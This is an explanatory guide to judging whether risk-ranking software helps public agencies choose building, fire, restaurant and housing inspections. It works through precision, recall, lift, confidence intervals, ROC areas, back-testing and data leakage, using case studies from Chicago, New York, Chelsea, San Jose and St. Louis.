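# Testing whether a risk-ranking tool improves on existing ways of choosing inspections

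## How inspections are chosen and what a ranking tool changes

Public agencies inspect buildings, restaurants and workplaces to check that they follow safety rules. Few agencies have enough inspectors to visit every place every year, so they need a way to choose where to send them. A risk-ranking tool is software that uses records such as past violations, fires and complaints to estimate how likely each place is to have a problem, then sorts the places by that estimate. An agency that buys or builds one hopes that inspectors working down from the top of the list will find more serious problems than they do now, with the same number of visits. The improvement depends as much on the agency's existing method as on the software, so a tool that would help a great deal in a city where supervisors pick inspections haphazardly may add nothing where they already pick well.

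### Five ways to choose

A complaint-based inspection follows a report from a tenant, customer, worker or neighbour. In American cities, people usually make these reports through 311, the telephone line and website for non-emergency requests. Routine inspections are of two kinds, and neither depends on a complaint or a risk score. In the first, inspectors follow a rota and visit places at fixed intervals, often because a law requires it. In the second, they use their own judgement, for example to return to an owner they distrust or a street they know. An agency can also choose places at random. In a targeted inspection, inspectors visit a place because a tool ranks it as high risk.

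Complaints are valuable because they come from people who have seen the place, but many problems are never reported. *Proactive home inspections* (Results for America, 2021) describes how renters in Syracuse, New York, lived with code violations because they did not know how to complain. A rota reaches such homes, but requires many visits to places with nothing wrong. A random draw does the same, and also gives a fair estimate of the base rate, the share of all places that would produce a finding if inspected. Judgement draws on knowledge that no database holds, but outsiders can hardly check it. A risk score may find unreported problems with fewer visits than a rota, but its developers usually have to build it from the records of places that someone chose to inspect, and those records can be misleading.

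Most agencies use a mix of methods, partly because the law leaves them little choice. The City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Department of Buildings Complaint-Based Inspections Audit* (2018) lists five kinds of inspection in one department: complaint-based visits, periodic checks of places such as schools and lifts, permit inspections, licence inspections and follow-up visits for court cases. New York's Fire Department also uses a risk score. According to council testimony in citymeetings.nyc's *How do the FDNY and HPD collaborate to prioritize building inspections?* (2024), more than 350 fire companies work from a computer ranking of buildings that is updated every month, in addition to answering complaints.

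Different ways of choosing inspections often select the same building. *Mice, roaches and failed inspections* (Ewing, 2026) describes an apartment building on Chicago's South Side with five failed annual inspections, dozens of 311 complaints and a court case against its owner. A tool that ranked this building first would have been correct but useless, because the inspection rota and the tenants had already identified it. A ranking tool improves on current practice only through added findings, meaning those that current practice would have missed with the same number of inspections.

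### Too many complaints in Chicago

The Chicago audit shows that an agency may have little room to choose its inspections. In 2016 the department received 49,936 complaints, excluding duplicates, and its budget had 189 inspector posts. That is about 264 complaints per post, not counting permit, licence or periodic work. The number of posts fell from 249 in 2008 to 173 in 2012 and had recovered only to 199 by 2017.

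In the first five months of 2017, the department met its own deadlines for 36.5% of the complaints it completed. The rate was 81% for homes without heat and 16% for general building violations. By mid-June, 5,473 of 9,419 open complaints were overdue. Of these, 199 were labelled "urgent" or "emergency", including reports of blocked exits and of water leaking down a lift shaft onto electrical wires. Two months earlier, the department had closed another 2,075 overdue complaints all at once, without acting on them.

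The City of Chicago Office of Inspector General found no common rule for deciding which complaints to take first. One supervisor went through new complaints daily and sorted them by urgency. Another printed them, stacked them on a desk and told inspectors to take one when they had time. Two supervisors gave priority to complaints from aldermen, the city's elected councillors. On management's instructions, most of the technical bureaus put permit inspections ahead of complaints because demand for permits was high and permits bring in fees.

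Eighteen months later, the inspector general's office recorded a smaller backlog of 1,855 overdue complaints in its *Department of Buildings Complaint-Based Inspections Follow-Up Inquiry* (2019), but still found no written procedure for ranking them. The department relied on its supervisors, who it said averaged 35 years in their trades. The city had meanwhile dropped the legal requirement to investigate every complaint within 21 days, and under its code the department was now to set priorities by public health and safety. In its *Follow-up to the Audit of the Department of Buildings' Permit Inspections Process* (2024), the office concluded that the department had not acted on the findings of an earlier audit of the competing permit work.

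In a "complaint-based" system, therefore, a resident decides whether to report a problem and a supervisor decides what to do next. Anyone testing a tool in such a department has to find out how supervisors make that decision in practice. The test could also overstate the tool's value. If the existing method is a stack of paper on a desk, almost any consistent rule might beat it, including a one-page list of which complaints are urgent, so a careful evaluator will test a simple written rule alongside the software.

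### What goes into a ranking and what comes out

New York's Fire Department runs one of the better documented tools, a model called ALARM (A Learning Approach to Risk Modeling). *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), from the New York City Office of Technology & Innovation, says the department first used ALARM in November 2019 and that it scores about 330,000 buildings. A machine-learning model uses fire incidents, housing characteristics and 311 data to estimate the probability that a fire will start in the building's structure. A separate risk ratio, based on the building's characteristics, past incidents and nearby felony crimes, represents the chance that a fire would injure or kill someone. The department combines the two into a score from one (highest risk) to nine (lowest). Among buildings with the same score, those with more residents come first.

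Two features of this design matter to an evaluator. First, ALARM estimates fires and casualties, whereas inspectors record violations. A crowded old building may deserve its high score and still have no violations when inspected, so a test that counted only violations would judge the tool on something its designers did not set out to predict. Second, ALARM uses 311 calls as an input, so its ranking depends in part on complaints, which it might one day compete with as a way of choosing inspections.

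Such tools are far from universal. New York's Department of Buildings and its housing department both inspect buildings, but neither listed any algorithmic tools for 2025 in the same report.

A newer type of tool detects conditions directly. Dallas has mounted cameras on its brush and bulky-waste trucks, and software checks the pictures for high weeds, litter and structural faults. The City of Dallas said in *Dallas City Council Approves the Use of Innovative AI Technology* (2025) that this would let inspectors concentrate on the highest-impact locations instead of driving around looking for problems. Cleveland has a similar system on a city car, which had covered about 158,000 parcels of land by May 2026, according to Data-Smart City Solutions' *New Tools to Improve the Quality of City Spaces*. City staff review the pictures before anyone drives out to inspect. Cameras, like rankings, don't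 give inspectors more time. In the same article, Dallas's chief data officer, Brita Andercheck, worries that the city would never have enough officers to examine everything the cameras picked up.

### The condition of a place and the finding on file

A staircase's true condition is whether it is safe or unsafe on a given day. A finding is what an inspector records, and the evaluator counts it as a success. Evaluators nearly always have only the findings, which can differ from the true conditions for several reasons.

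When an inspector couldn't get in, Chicago's department could close the complaint as "no entry" and investigate no further, which left the condition unknown. A problem may also be gone by the time anyone looks. One Chicago bureau worked through its backlog by calling the people who had made the oldest complaints, and it often closed the case as "no cause" because the condition no longer existed. The department also used "no cause" when it decided that the situation in a complaint did not exist, so no one can tell from its records whether a complaint was a false alarm or a real hazard that ended during the wait.

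The number of violations found also depends on how thoroughly inspectors look. Inspectors in Syracuse used to check the item in the complaint and seldom anything else. In a programme the city piloted in 2017, they worked through a full checklist at every visit. In six weeks, the pilot's inspectors identified 115 violations on their own initiative, 229% more than other inspectors averaged. Syracuse also gave its inspectors software that predicts code violations, but a Results for America case study dates their use of it to 2018, after the pilot, so the software would not explain the increase. The programme also changed several other things at once, including territories and contact with tenants. The same case study counts a later fall in recorded violations, from 9,243 in 2015 to 7,792 in 2019, as a success too. Both readings may be right, since inspectors can uncover more at first and owners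 can then repair more. But if a rise and a fall both count as success, the number of recorded violations cannot show whether a tool works.

In Dallas, the number of violations found depends on the stage at which they are counted. Cameras flagged possible violations at more than 21,000 properties, according to TechSpot's *Dallas garbage trucks are using AI cameras to flag code violations*, and the software gave each a "blight score" from 1 to 4. *AI-powered cameras on Dallas trash trucks result in almost 4,000 notices* (Brown, 2026) reports 57 citations. Flags are a poor measure of success because they are the tool's own output and the cameras cannot see above fences. Citations undercount violations, since Andercheck says that about 80% of owners comply after a letter, so most real violations would never reach a citation. A notice that a staff member has checked against the property would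 be a more sensible measure than either.

### Three jobs for a tool

Agencies can use a ranking to put complaints in order, to choose among places that nobody complained about, or to replace complaints altogether.

Chicago's backlog makes ordering complaints a natural use for a ranking tool. The tool should then be compared with the way supervisors already work through the queue. If the agency gets to every complaint within the year anyway, a better order brings inspectors to the worst cases sooner but adds few findings, so the evaluator should measure days of waiting. If some complaints never get a visit, the order determines which problems the agency misses.

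When a tool chooses among places without complaints, the alternatives are the rota and inspectors' own picks. New York's fire companies use their ranking largely in this way, and so do the Syracuse inspectors who plan routes with predictive software while tenants can still request a visit. This is probably where a tool can most easily improve on existing methods, since a rota makes little use of what the agency knows about each place.

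Replacing complaints is much harder, because the ranking has to beat the whole existing mix of inspections, including visits where a resident has already pointed out the fault. A tool that uses 311 calls as an input still depends on complaints, and it may get worse if people stop calling. Stephen Goldsmith, a former mayor who wrote the Data-Smart City Solutions article, warns that residents do stop calling when problems persist. The law may also be an obstacle. Even after it was amended, Chicago's code required the department to investigate complaints that the department considered reasonable.

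### What to settle before the test

An evaluator should write down five things before looking at any results, because a choice made afterwards can turn a failure into a success.

The usual measures of a ranking tool all depend on five decisions: the population, the finding, the capacity, the period and current practice. The population is every place the agency could inspect, together with the unit of counting. New York's Fire Department inspects buildings, not apartments, so a block of 200 flats counts once. The finding needs a definition that an inspector could apply without knowing why the visit took place. Capacity, or k, is the number of inspections the agency can make in the period after permit work and other duties. A count of staff is not enough to establish capacity, and Chicago's department could not even tell its auditors how many inspectors each bureau had. The period has to suit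 the hazard. Chicago's deadlines ran from 3 days for a home without heat to 90 days for a garage demolition inspection. Current practice is what the agency does now, whatever its manual prescribes. The measures that depend on these decisions include precision (the hit rate among the top-ranked places), recall (the share of all problem places that the ranking reaches) and lift (a hit rate divided by a comparison rate).

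The calculations use an invented city with 10,000 buildings. A finding is a serious violation, and 1,000 of the buildings have one. Inspectors can make 1,200 inspections during the one-year period. They currently inspect all 1,000 buildings with a complaint and make 200 routine inspections among the rest.

| Invented city | Buildings | With a serious violation | Share | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
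| Complaint | 1,000 | 280 | 28% | 1,000 |
| No complaint | 9,000 | 720 | 8% | 200 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 1,200 |

Suppose for now that inspectors always get in and record every serious violation, and that routine inspections do no better than a random draw. The city would then expect to find 280 serious violations through complaints and 16 through routine visits, 296 in all. A tool that only reorders the complaints cannot raise that number, because the city already visits all of those buildings. A tool that picks the 200 routine visits has to find more than 16 violations to be an improvement. A tool that replaces complaints altogether would have to find more than 296 with the same 1,200 inspections.

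## Calculating precision, recall and lift

Precision, recall and lift all use the number of findings among the places at the top of a list. The formulas below calculate lift relative to the base rate.

### The formulas

Let N be the number of places in the population and P the number of them that would produce a finding if inspected, so that the base rate is P ÷ N. Capacity is k, and h is the number of findings among the k places that a method ranks highest. Then:

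- precision at k = h ÷ k
- recall at k = h ÷ P
- lift at k = (h ÷ k) ÷ (P ÷ N)

Rearranging the formula for lift links it to recall:

- recall at k = lift × (k ÷ N)

A city that inspects 2% of its buildings at random can expect to reach 2% of its problem buildings. With a lift of 4, the same number of inspections reaches 8% of them.

Suppose the invented city now has a tool that ranks all 10,000 of its buildings, of which 1,000 have a serious violation. The top 200 buildings on the list include 80 with a serious violation, and the top 1,000 include 250. The city's 1,000 complaint-based inspections find 280.

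| Invented city | Inspections (k) | Findings (h) | Precision or hit rate | Lift | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool, top 200 | 200 | 80 | 40% | 4.0 | 8% |
| Tool, top 1,000 | 1,000 | 250 | 25% | 2.5 | 25% |
| Complaints | 1,000 | 280 | 28% | 2.8 | 28% |
| Random draw | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 1.0 | 10% |

Precision and recall are equal in the rows with 1,000 inspections only because the city also has 1,000 problem buildings, which makes k and P the same. They differ widely at 200 inspections, where even a perfect list would find only 200 of the 1,000 problem buildings, a recall of 20%. Low recall often results from the agency having few inspectors, so it is weak evidence about the tool.

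Precision is the easiest of the three to measure because an agency can calculate it from the inspections it makes. Recall and lift also require P, which an agency knows only if it has inspected everything or a random sample.

### Comparing methods at the same k

A vendor could truthfully tell the invented city that the tool has a hit rate of 40%, compared with 28% for complaints. But if the city then stopped answering complaints and inspected the tool's top 1,000 instead, it would find 30 fewer serious violations a year.

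The vendor's comparison is invalid because it sets 200 inspections chosen by the tool against 1,000 prompted by complaints. A ranking puts its best candidates first, so its hit rate usually falls as inspectors work down the list. Buildings ranked from 201 to 1,000 contain 170 violations, a hit rate of 21%, compared with 28% for complaints. If inspectors took 200 complaints at random, they would expect to find 56 violations, against 80 for the tool's top 200. With 1,000 inspections each, complaints find 280 violations and the tool finds 250. The tool is therefore better for a small programme, but it would find fewer violations if it replaced complaints entirely.

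The figure of 56 findings assumes that the city handles complaints in no particular order. Supervisors who put urgent ones first might find more than 56 in their first 200, and an evaluator should use their actual order if the records show it. The tool's 80 findings may not all be additional, because some of those buildings may also have complaints and would get a visit anyway.

k should match the number of inspections the agency can make. Data Science for Social Good's *Data-Driven Inspections for Safer Housing in San Jose, California* describes a model built in 2017 for the city's code enforcement office, which inspects more than 4,500 apartment buildings, hotels and similar properties. The analysts measured the model's precision among the top 300 properties, about three months of work. They counted only violations likely to threaten residents' health or safety, because the city cared more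 about exposed wiring than about cars parked in front yards. If an agency isn't sure how many inspections it can make, the evaluator should report precision at several values of k to show where one method overtakes another.

Counting inspections is a simplification when some take ten times as long as others. Comparing the methods over equal inspector hours may be fairer. A study of tenant outreach in St. Louis, discussed below, shows how much difference this can make.

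### How certain is a hit rate of 40%?

The tool found 80 violations in 200 inspections, and that count is a fact about one year. The city wants to know what the tool would find in other, similar years, and for that the 40% is only an estimate. The usual approximate 95% confidence interval for a hit rate p from k inspections is:

- p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ k)

For 80 out of 200, the square root is 0.035 and the margin is 0.068, so the interval runs from about 33% to 47%. Dividing both ends by the 10% base rate gives a lift between 3.3 and 4.7. The interval for lift is wider if the base rate is also an estimate.

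A smaller pilot would leave much more doubt. If inspectors visited 50 buildings and found violations in 20, the hit rate would again be 40%, but the interval would run from 26% to 54%. That range includes the 28% hit rate of complaint-based inspections, so the pilot could not show that the tool was better. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many inspections.

Even a larger sample can leave the comparison uncertain. With 1,000 inspections each, the interval is 22% to 28% for the tool and 25% to 31% for complaints. If the two sets of inspections were separate samples, the interval for the difference would run from about 1 point in the tool's favour to 7 points in favour of complaints. Complaints did better that year, but the evaluator shouldn't promise that they will do better the next year.

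The formula also assumes that each inspection adds independent information. If one landlord owns 40 of the 200 buildings and neglects all of them, the sample provides less evidence than 200 independent inspections would, so the interval should be wider. The same applies if one strict inspector made most of the visits. For small samples, or hit rates close to 0% or 100%, statisticians prefer the Wilson interval, which never extends below 0% or above 100%. For 80 hits out of 200, it is nearly the same as the interval from the formula.

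### The base rate limits the lift

A hit rate cannot exceed 100%, so lift cannot exceed 1 divided by the base rate, which is 10 in the invented city. When the agency has more inspections than there are problem places, the maximum lift is lower, at N ÷ k. With its full 1,200 inspections, the invented city could find at most 1,000 problem places, giving a hit rate of 83% and a lift of 8.3.

Base rates vary widely, so the highest possible lift does too. According to the City of Chicago's *Food Inspection Forecasting*, about 15% of the city's food inspections found at least one critical violation. If that is close to the base rate, no tool for choosing restaurants there could have a lift above 6.7. Where half of all places have a problem, the highest possible lift is 2. A fire-inspection trial in Washington also had a high base rate.

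For this reason, lifts from different cities cannot be compared. In the invented city, a lift of 4 means that inspectors find a serious violation at 40% of the addresses they visit. In a city with a base rate of 50%, a tool that was always right would have a lift of only 2. Ranking the two tools by lift would favor the first, even though it is wrong about 60% of the addresses it selects.

Lift can also change within one city when the evaluator changes the definition of a finding. *Can We Predict Where Housing-related Public Health Problems Exist Using City Data?*, an article from Data-Smart City Solutions, reports that inspectors in Chelsea, Massachusetts, recorded at least one housing code violation at 54% of the properties they inspected between 2015 and 2019. They recorded infestations at 18% and garbage in living areas at 11%. If those were the base rates, the highest possible lift would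 be 1.9 for any violation, 5.6 for infestations and 9 for garbage. A developer who wanted an impressive lift could get one by picking a rare violation. Reports of lift should therefore always include the base rate, the capacity and the definition of a finding.

### Chelsea: a gain of 1.8 or 1.5?

Chelsea is also the clearest example of how lift depends on the comparison rate. It is a small, crowded city near Boston where almost 70% of residents rent. In 2015 it began inspecting homes without waiting for complaints. Inspectors met monthly to choose properties or blocks, relying mainly on how the buildings looked from outside and what they knew from the job.

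Katharine Robb, a public health researcher at Harvard, worked with the city to test whether a model could improve on inspectors' choices. Her team used records from 1,611 inspected properties, set aside 20% of them to check the model, and estimated the probability of a violation for all 5,989 residential properties in the city. In Data-Smart City Solutions' *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Robb reports that 45% of visits found at least one violation when inspectors chose the properties. If the city instead inspected the 600 properties with the highest estimated probabilities, which is about as many as it can inspect in a year, she expects 81% to have at least one. Dividing 81 by 45 gives the study's main result, a 1.8-fold gain.

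The published abstract, *Using Integrated City Data and Machine Learning to Identify and Intervene Early* (2022), gives a different rate that could serve as the comparison: 54% of the inspected properties had violations. The researchers describe those properties as representative of the city's housing stock, so 54% is an estimate of the base rate. Dividing 81 by 54 gives a gain of 1.5.

| Chelsea, 600 inspections | Hit rate | Properties or visits with a violation | Gain from the model |
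|---|---|---|---|
| Model's top 600 (predicted) | 81% | 486 | |
| Inspectors' choice, per visit | 45% | 270 | 1.8-fold |
| Inspected properties, per property | 54% | 324 | 1.5-fold |

Taken at face value, the two lower rates imply that experienced inspectors did worse than a random draw. That is possible, since one inspector told the researchers that many nice-looking homes turn out to have violations. But the gap could also arise because the 45% is a share of visits and the 54% is a share of properties. Suppose inspectors visited 100 properties, found violations at 54, and later made 20 return visits on which they found nothing new. They would have found violations at 54% of properties but on only 45% of visits. The 81% is also a share of properties, so it is better compared with the 54%. The 54% may even describe current practice, because inspectors chose those 1,611 properties themselves,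 often a whole street at a time.

*Hiding in Plain Sight* applies the 1.8-fold gain to violations of any kind, but *Saving Lives, Time, and Money*, a summary for city leaders by Robb, de Jong and colleagues (2021), applies it to "health-threatening" violations. The share of inspected properties with a high-risk violation, such as a missing smoke detector or an infestation, is also 45%, which may be a coincidence. Anyone who reuses the 1.8-fold figure should first confirm that both rates count the same thing.

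The 81% is a prediction, which matters more than the choice between 1.8 and 1.5. No inspector worked through the list. The team set aside 20% of the properties, about 322, which is too few to observe the rate among 600 top-ranked properties. Chelsea planned a trial, but it suspended routine inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and had not resumed them when Robb wrote her account.

Some of the records may also date from after the inspections whose results the model was supposed to predict. *Supplemental Table 2*, the study's list of variables, includes building permits, fines and service calls up to 2019, while the inspections began in 2015. If an owner took out a permit to repair a fault that an inspector had just found, the model could have learned to predict the fault from the permit.

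If the 81% held up, the model would still be good. Its lift of 1.5 would be a large part of the maximum possible in Chelsea, which is about 1.9. A lift of 1.8 over the base rate would require violations at 97% of the chosen properties. Recall would be modest, at about 15% of the properties with violations (1.5 × 600 ÷ 5,989).

The comparison rate can also change over time, as it did in San Jose. Between 2011 and 2014, 46% of the city's inspections found serious violations. In 2015 the city introduced a simple system of tiers that used each property's past inspections and violations to decide how often to visit. Afterwards the rate was 59%, though other changes may have contributed to the rise. A hypothetical tool with a precision of 70% would have a lift of 1.5 against the old rate but only 1.2 against the new one. An evaluator who used the old rate would credit the tool with an improvement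 that the city may already have made with a simple rule.

### Accuracy and the area under the ROC curve

Developers often report how well a tool sorts the whole population, although inspectors will see only the top of the list. The simplest such measure is accuracy, the share of places that a tool classifies correctly. In the invented city, a "tool" that labels every building safe classifies 9,000 of 10,000 buildings correctly, so its accuracy is 90%, but it finds no violations. If the real tool's top 200 buildings are treated as predicted violations and the rest as predicted safe, it correctly classifies 80 buildings with violations and 8,880 without. Its accuracy is 89.6%, lower than that of the tool that finds no violations.

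The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of problem places above a cut-off against the share of problem-free places above it, as the cut-off moves down the ranking. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen problem place ranks higher than a randomly chosen problem-free one. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

The invented city has 1,000 × 9,000 such pairs, and the area gives them all equal weight, although most involve buildings that no inspector will visit this year. If the city's tool is no better than chance beyond its top 1,000, its area is about 0.59, which many data scientists would consider poor. A rival tool that is good at identifying safe buildings might have only 100 violations in its bottom 5,000, 40 in its top 200, and the other 860 spread evenly in between. Its area would be 0.72, but it would find half as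 many violations as the first tool with 200 inspections, and about 183 against 250 with 1,000. The rival would be the better choice only if the city could inspect thousands of buildings.

Many researchers recommend the precision-recall curve when problems are rare, because it leaves out the large number of problem-free places that a tool correctly ranks low. The curve plots precision against recall as the cut-off moves down the list. The area under it covers every cut-off, including those far beyond an agency's capacity, so the tool with the largest area is not necessarily the best.

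### Reaching tenants in St. Louis

*Beyond Eviction Prediction* (Mashiat, DiChristofano and colleagues, 2024) tested both areas on evictions, where the "inspection" is a caseworker's visit to offer help. The study ranked multi-unit properties in and around St. Louis, Missouri, by the risk of a court eviction filing within three months. It then simulated routes for a team of caseworkers and counted the evictions at the properties the team would reach. Every version allowed the same total time, including travel and knocking on each door. The base rate was 1.9%.

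The researchers built one model from past evictions alone, added neighbourhood data for another, and added details of the owners for the fullest version.

| Data in the model | Area under ROC curve | Area under precision-recall curve | Evictions reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past evictions | 0.75 | 0.38 | 677 |
| Past evictions and neighbourhood | 0.84 | 0.37 | 919 |
| Past evictions, neighbourhood and owner | 0.89 | 0.42 | 936 |

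Adding neighbourhood data allowed the tool to reach 36% more evictions. It also increased the area under the ROC curve but slightly reduced the area under the precision-recall curve. Adding owner data then produced the largest rise in the precision-recall area, but the tool reached only 17 more evictions. Mashiat and colleagues concluded that the ROC area tracked the practical result better, although the usual advice for rare events is to use the precision-recall area.

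Three versions of a model in one simulation are too few to overturn that advice. The simulated caseworkers also went fairly far down the list, visiting between 6% and 15% of properties, which may favour a measure that covers the whole ranking. The ROC area was a poor guide to how much the owner data helped, because adding the data raised the area by 0.05 but improved the result by less than 2%. It is safer to conclude that neither area can replace a count of findings at the planned capacity.

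The study also shows why the unit of effort matters. In the same total time, the fullest model reached 936 evictions, 8.5% more than the 863 reached by visiting whole neighbourhoods with many recent evictions. Per property visited, the model did more than five times as well. It reached its 936 evictions at 2,299 properties, which the researchers report as a "discovery rate" of 40.7%, while the neighbourhood method covered 11,460 properties and had a rate of 7.5%. The two comparisons differ because the model favoured large apartment buildings, where each visit takes longer.

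The discovery rate also differs from precision because it divides evictions by properties, and a large building can have several evictions. Based on the eviction rates that Mashiat and colleagues give for their medium-risk and high-risk groups, only about 15% of the chosen properties had any eviction. That is a lift of about 8 over the base rate, but treating the 40.7% discovery rate as precision would overstate precision almost threefold.

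Sorting properties by their number of recent evictions, with no model, reached 731 evictions. The machine learning model that used the same kind of information, past evictions alone, reached 677.

### Recall when only known cases count

Calculating recall requires the total number of problem places, but sometimes an evaluator knows only those already discovered. Shomali, Freeman and colleagues (2026) faced this difficulty in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, which ranked American massage businesses by how likely they were to sell commercial sex. Their model used anonymised phone-location data, such as when customers came and how long they stayed. The researchers matched phone numbers to link 920 of the 19,567 businesses to advertisements on an adult services website, and treated those 920 as known illicit sites. The other 18,647 might be lawful or might advertise elsewhere.

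The researchers repeatedly hid a fifth of the known sites from the model, trained it on the rest, and checked how high the hidden sites ranked. The top 10% of the list contained 52.8% of the hidden sites, with a 95% confidence interval of 47% to 59%. Dividing this recall of 52.8% by the 10% of the list selected gives a lift of 5.3.

| Part of the list | Known illicit sites reached | Lift over a random draw |
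|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.0% | 17.0 |
| Top 5% | 40.5% | 8.1 |
| Top 10% | 52.8% | 5.3 |
| Top 20% | 68.2% | 3.4 |

The same ranking has a lift of 17 or 3.4 depending on how far down the list investigators go, which is another reason to always quote a lift with its k. Both figures compare the ranking with a random draw. Shomali and colleagues suggest that acting on complaints and tips comes close to random selection, but they did not test this, and police who follow good tips may do considerably better than random.

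The 52.8% is recall among known sites, and recall among all illicit sites could be quite different. The top 10% of the list is about 1,957 businesses. Shomali and colleagues cite an estimate of 9,000 illicit massage businesses in the United States. If all 9,000 were on the list, even a perfect top 10% could hold only 22% of them, for a maximum lift of 2.2. Many are probably missing from the list, so this is an extreme case, but a lift of 5.3 for all illicit sites is possible only if the list contains fewer than about 3,700 of them. The researchers describe their results as "conservative lower bounds", arguing that undiscovered sites should also rank high. That would follow only if such sites were few and behaved like the known ones. Owners who avoid advertising may differ in other ways too, and the researchers acknowledge that their model may have learned the habits of businesses that advertise.

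Precision is even less certain. If the model ranked all 920 known sites as well as it ranked the hidden ones, about 486 would be in the top 10%, making up 25% of the businesses in that group. The rest are unconfirmed, so the true precision could be anywhere from 25% to 100%. For the same reason, Shomali and colleagues say that ordinary precision and recall are undefined for their data.

Their headline ROC area of 0.97 comes from a test that ranked single weeks of activity, in which the model could train on other weeks from the same business. When the researchers tested the model on businesses excluded entirely from training, the area was 0.83. The lower figure is the relevant one because investigators visit businesses, most of which are not confirmed as illicit in the training data.

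## Testing the ranking on past inspections

An evaluator can calculate precision only for places whose condition someone has recorded, and the agency's past inspections are the easiest source of those records. A back-test ranks places using what the agency knew on an earlier date, then checks the ranking against the agency's later inspections. It takes none of the inspectors' time, so it usually comes before a field trial.

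### The steps

1. Choose a cut-off date and train the model only on records that existed before it.
2. Freeze the model. From here on, nobody changes its data, its settings or the definition of a finding.
3. List the places that inspectors visited in the period after the cut-off, and rank them with the model, using each place's record as it stood on the cut-off date.
4. Rank the same places by a simple rule, and again by the order in which inspectors really visited them.
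5. Count the findings among the top k on each list.
6. Move the cut-off forward and repeat.

In step 5, k has to be smaller than the number of places on the list. In the invented city, any ordering of the year's 1,200 visits, even an alphabetical one, reaches all 296 serious violations by the end, so two methods can differ only in how many they reach early. A sensible k is the number of inspections the agency can do in part of the period, such as the first month of a two-month period.

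Step 6 guards against an unusual year. Data Science for Social Good explains the method with San Jose's housing model. The analysts predicted the inspections of 2014 from what the city knew before 1 January 2014, checked the predictions, and did the same for 2015 and 2016. They preferred a model that did reliably well to one that did very well in one year and poorly in another. They also built more than 100,000 models before choosing. With that many candidates, some will do well in all three years by luck, and the chosen model's score will overstate its later performance. The usual remedy is to set aside data from one more period until the analysts have chosen a model, then test only that model on it, once.

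Some developers, including Chelsea's team, set aside a share of the buildings for testing instead of a later period. This tests whether the model works on unfamiliar buildings, but the model may have learned from inspections made after the ones it is predicting. Splitting the records by date is closer to what an agency does, since it has to choose next year's inspections using this year's records.

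### Leakage

Leakage is the use of information that the agency would not have had when it chose the inspection. Most often, someone added the information after the visit. For example, an inspector finds a fault in March, the city issues a fine in April, and an analyst who extracts the records in December includes the fine in the model's data. The model then uses the fine to "predict" the fault that led to it. Chelsea's building permits may have caused the same problem. Return visits and the current status of a case are other likely sources of leakage.

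To prevent leakage, the evaluator has to know when each entry reached the database, which may be weeks after the event it describes. Fields that staff overwrite are a bigger problem because the old value is lost. Unless the agency kept a dated copy of the database, leaving those fields out is safest.

The error is common among professional researchers. Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* lists 41 reviews, from 30 fields, that found leakage in a total of 648 papers. When the Princeton researchers corrected the error in studies of civil war, complex models predicted no better than logistic regression, a much older and simpler statistical method.

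*Continuous Risk-Based Scheduling for Food Safety Inspection* (Bhat, Zhu and Gupta, 2026) describes a mistake of this kind in the researchers' own work. Their tool moves a restaurant up the queue when customers post worrying reviews after its latest inspection. An early version compared the reviews with the wrong date, so it counted reviews as new even when an inspector had checked the restaurant since they were posted. The tool seemed to have flagged one restaurant 309 days before the county closed it. With the right date, the figure was 209 days, and another restaurant's apparent early warning disappeared. The researchers noticed the error because the tool had responded to a review posted eight months before the test began. Checking the dates behind any result that looks too good can catch such errors.

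### Past violations as a rival method

Agencies can already rank inspections by past violations, so a model that does no better than that ranking isn't worth paying for. Comparing the model only with current practice can hide whether it beats such a simple rule. In *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), models that picked the 100 people at greatest risk of homelessness did about ten times as well as an approximation of the existing process, but only about 20% better than a rule that put previously homeless people first. Most of the improvement was therefore available without a model.

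A test on past inspections can mislead if the sample is unrepresentative, as happened with restaurants in Seattle. In 2013 Kang and colleagues reported that words in Yelp reviews separated clean restaurants from dirty ones with 83% accuracy, better than the restaurants' own inspection histories did. For *Is Yelp Actually Cleaning Up the Restaurant Industry?* (2019), Altenburger and Ho obtained the original code and found that the test had used only 612 of about 13,000 inspections. Half were the very worst and half had perfect scores, with none in between. The perfect ones also came from the top of a file sorted by restaurant, so the same restaurants appeared repeatedly and a model could do well by recognising their names.

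When Altenburger and Ho drew the clean restaurants at random, the accuracy of predictions from review words fell to 69%, compared with 71% for predictions from inspection history. On the full set of inspections, the figures were 62% and 67% (averaged over the clean and dirty groups so that the larger clean group did not dominate). Adding Yelp data to what the health department already knew did not improve the predictions. An evaluator should test on every inspection in the period, including those with middling results, because inspectors cannot skip the restaurants that are hard to classify.

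### Chicago: the same visits in a different order

The back-test of Chicago's restaurant inspection model is probably the best known, and other researchers have been able to examine the model in detail because the city published its data and code. Analysts trained the model on 17,075 routine inspections from September 2011 to April 2014. They tested it on 1,637 inspections from September and October 2014, of which 258 found at least one critical violation, usually food kept at the wrong temperature.

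Inspectors worked as usual during those two months. Afterwards, the analysts scored each restaurant and simulated a new order for the same visits, with the riskiest restaurants first and the same number of visits each day. The City of Chicago calls this a "retrodiction".

| Order of the 1,637 visits | Critical violations in the first half | Share of the 258 |
|---|---|---|
| Random (expected) | 129 | 50% |
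| Actual | 141 | 55% |
| Model | 178 | 69% |

The model's order would have put 37 more violations in the first half, 26% more than the actual order did. It would have reached restaurants with critical violations 7.4 days sooner on average. The difference varied widely, with a standard deviation of 25 days, and some restaurants with violations would have been inspected later than they actually were. A perfect order would have reached all 258 in about the first ten days.

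Inspections in either order reached the same 258 violations by the end of October. Every restaurant in the test had received a visit, so the model could only change when inspectors arrived. That suited the city's purpose, since it visits most restaurants once or twice a year whatever their score. But it also means the seven days are not evidence that the tool finds more violations.

Some accounts describe the test as if inspectors had followed the ranking. Route Fifty's *How Chicago Is Catching Restaurant Health Violations Faster* (2015) wrongly reported that inspectors had gone to the high-risk restaurants first over two months. Bhat and colleagues, writing 11 years later, still call the exercise a "pilot deployment" that found violations "weeks earlier". The city publicly launched the system in July 2015 with its announcement, *Mayor Emanuel Announces New Innovative System to Prioritize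 Food Safety Health Inspections* (2015).

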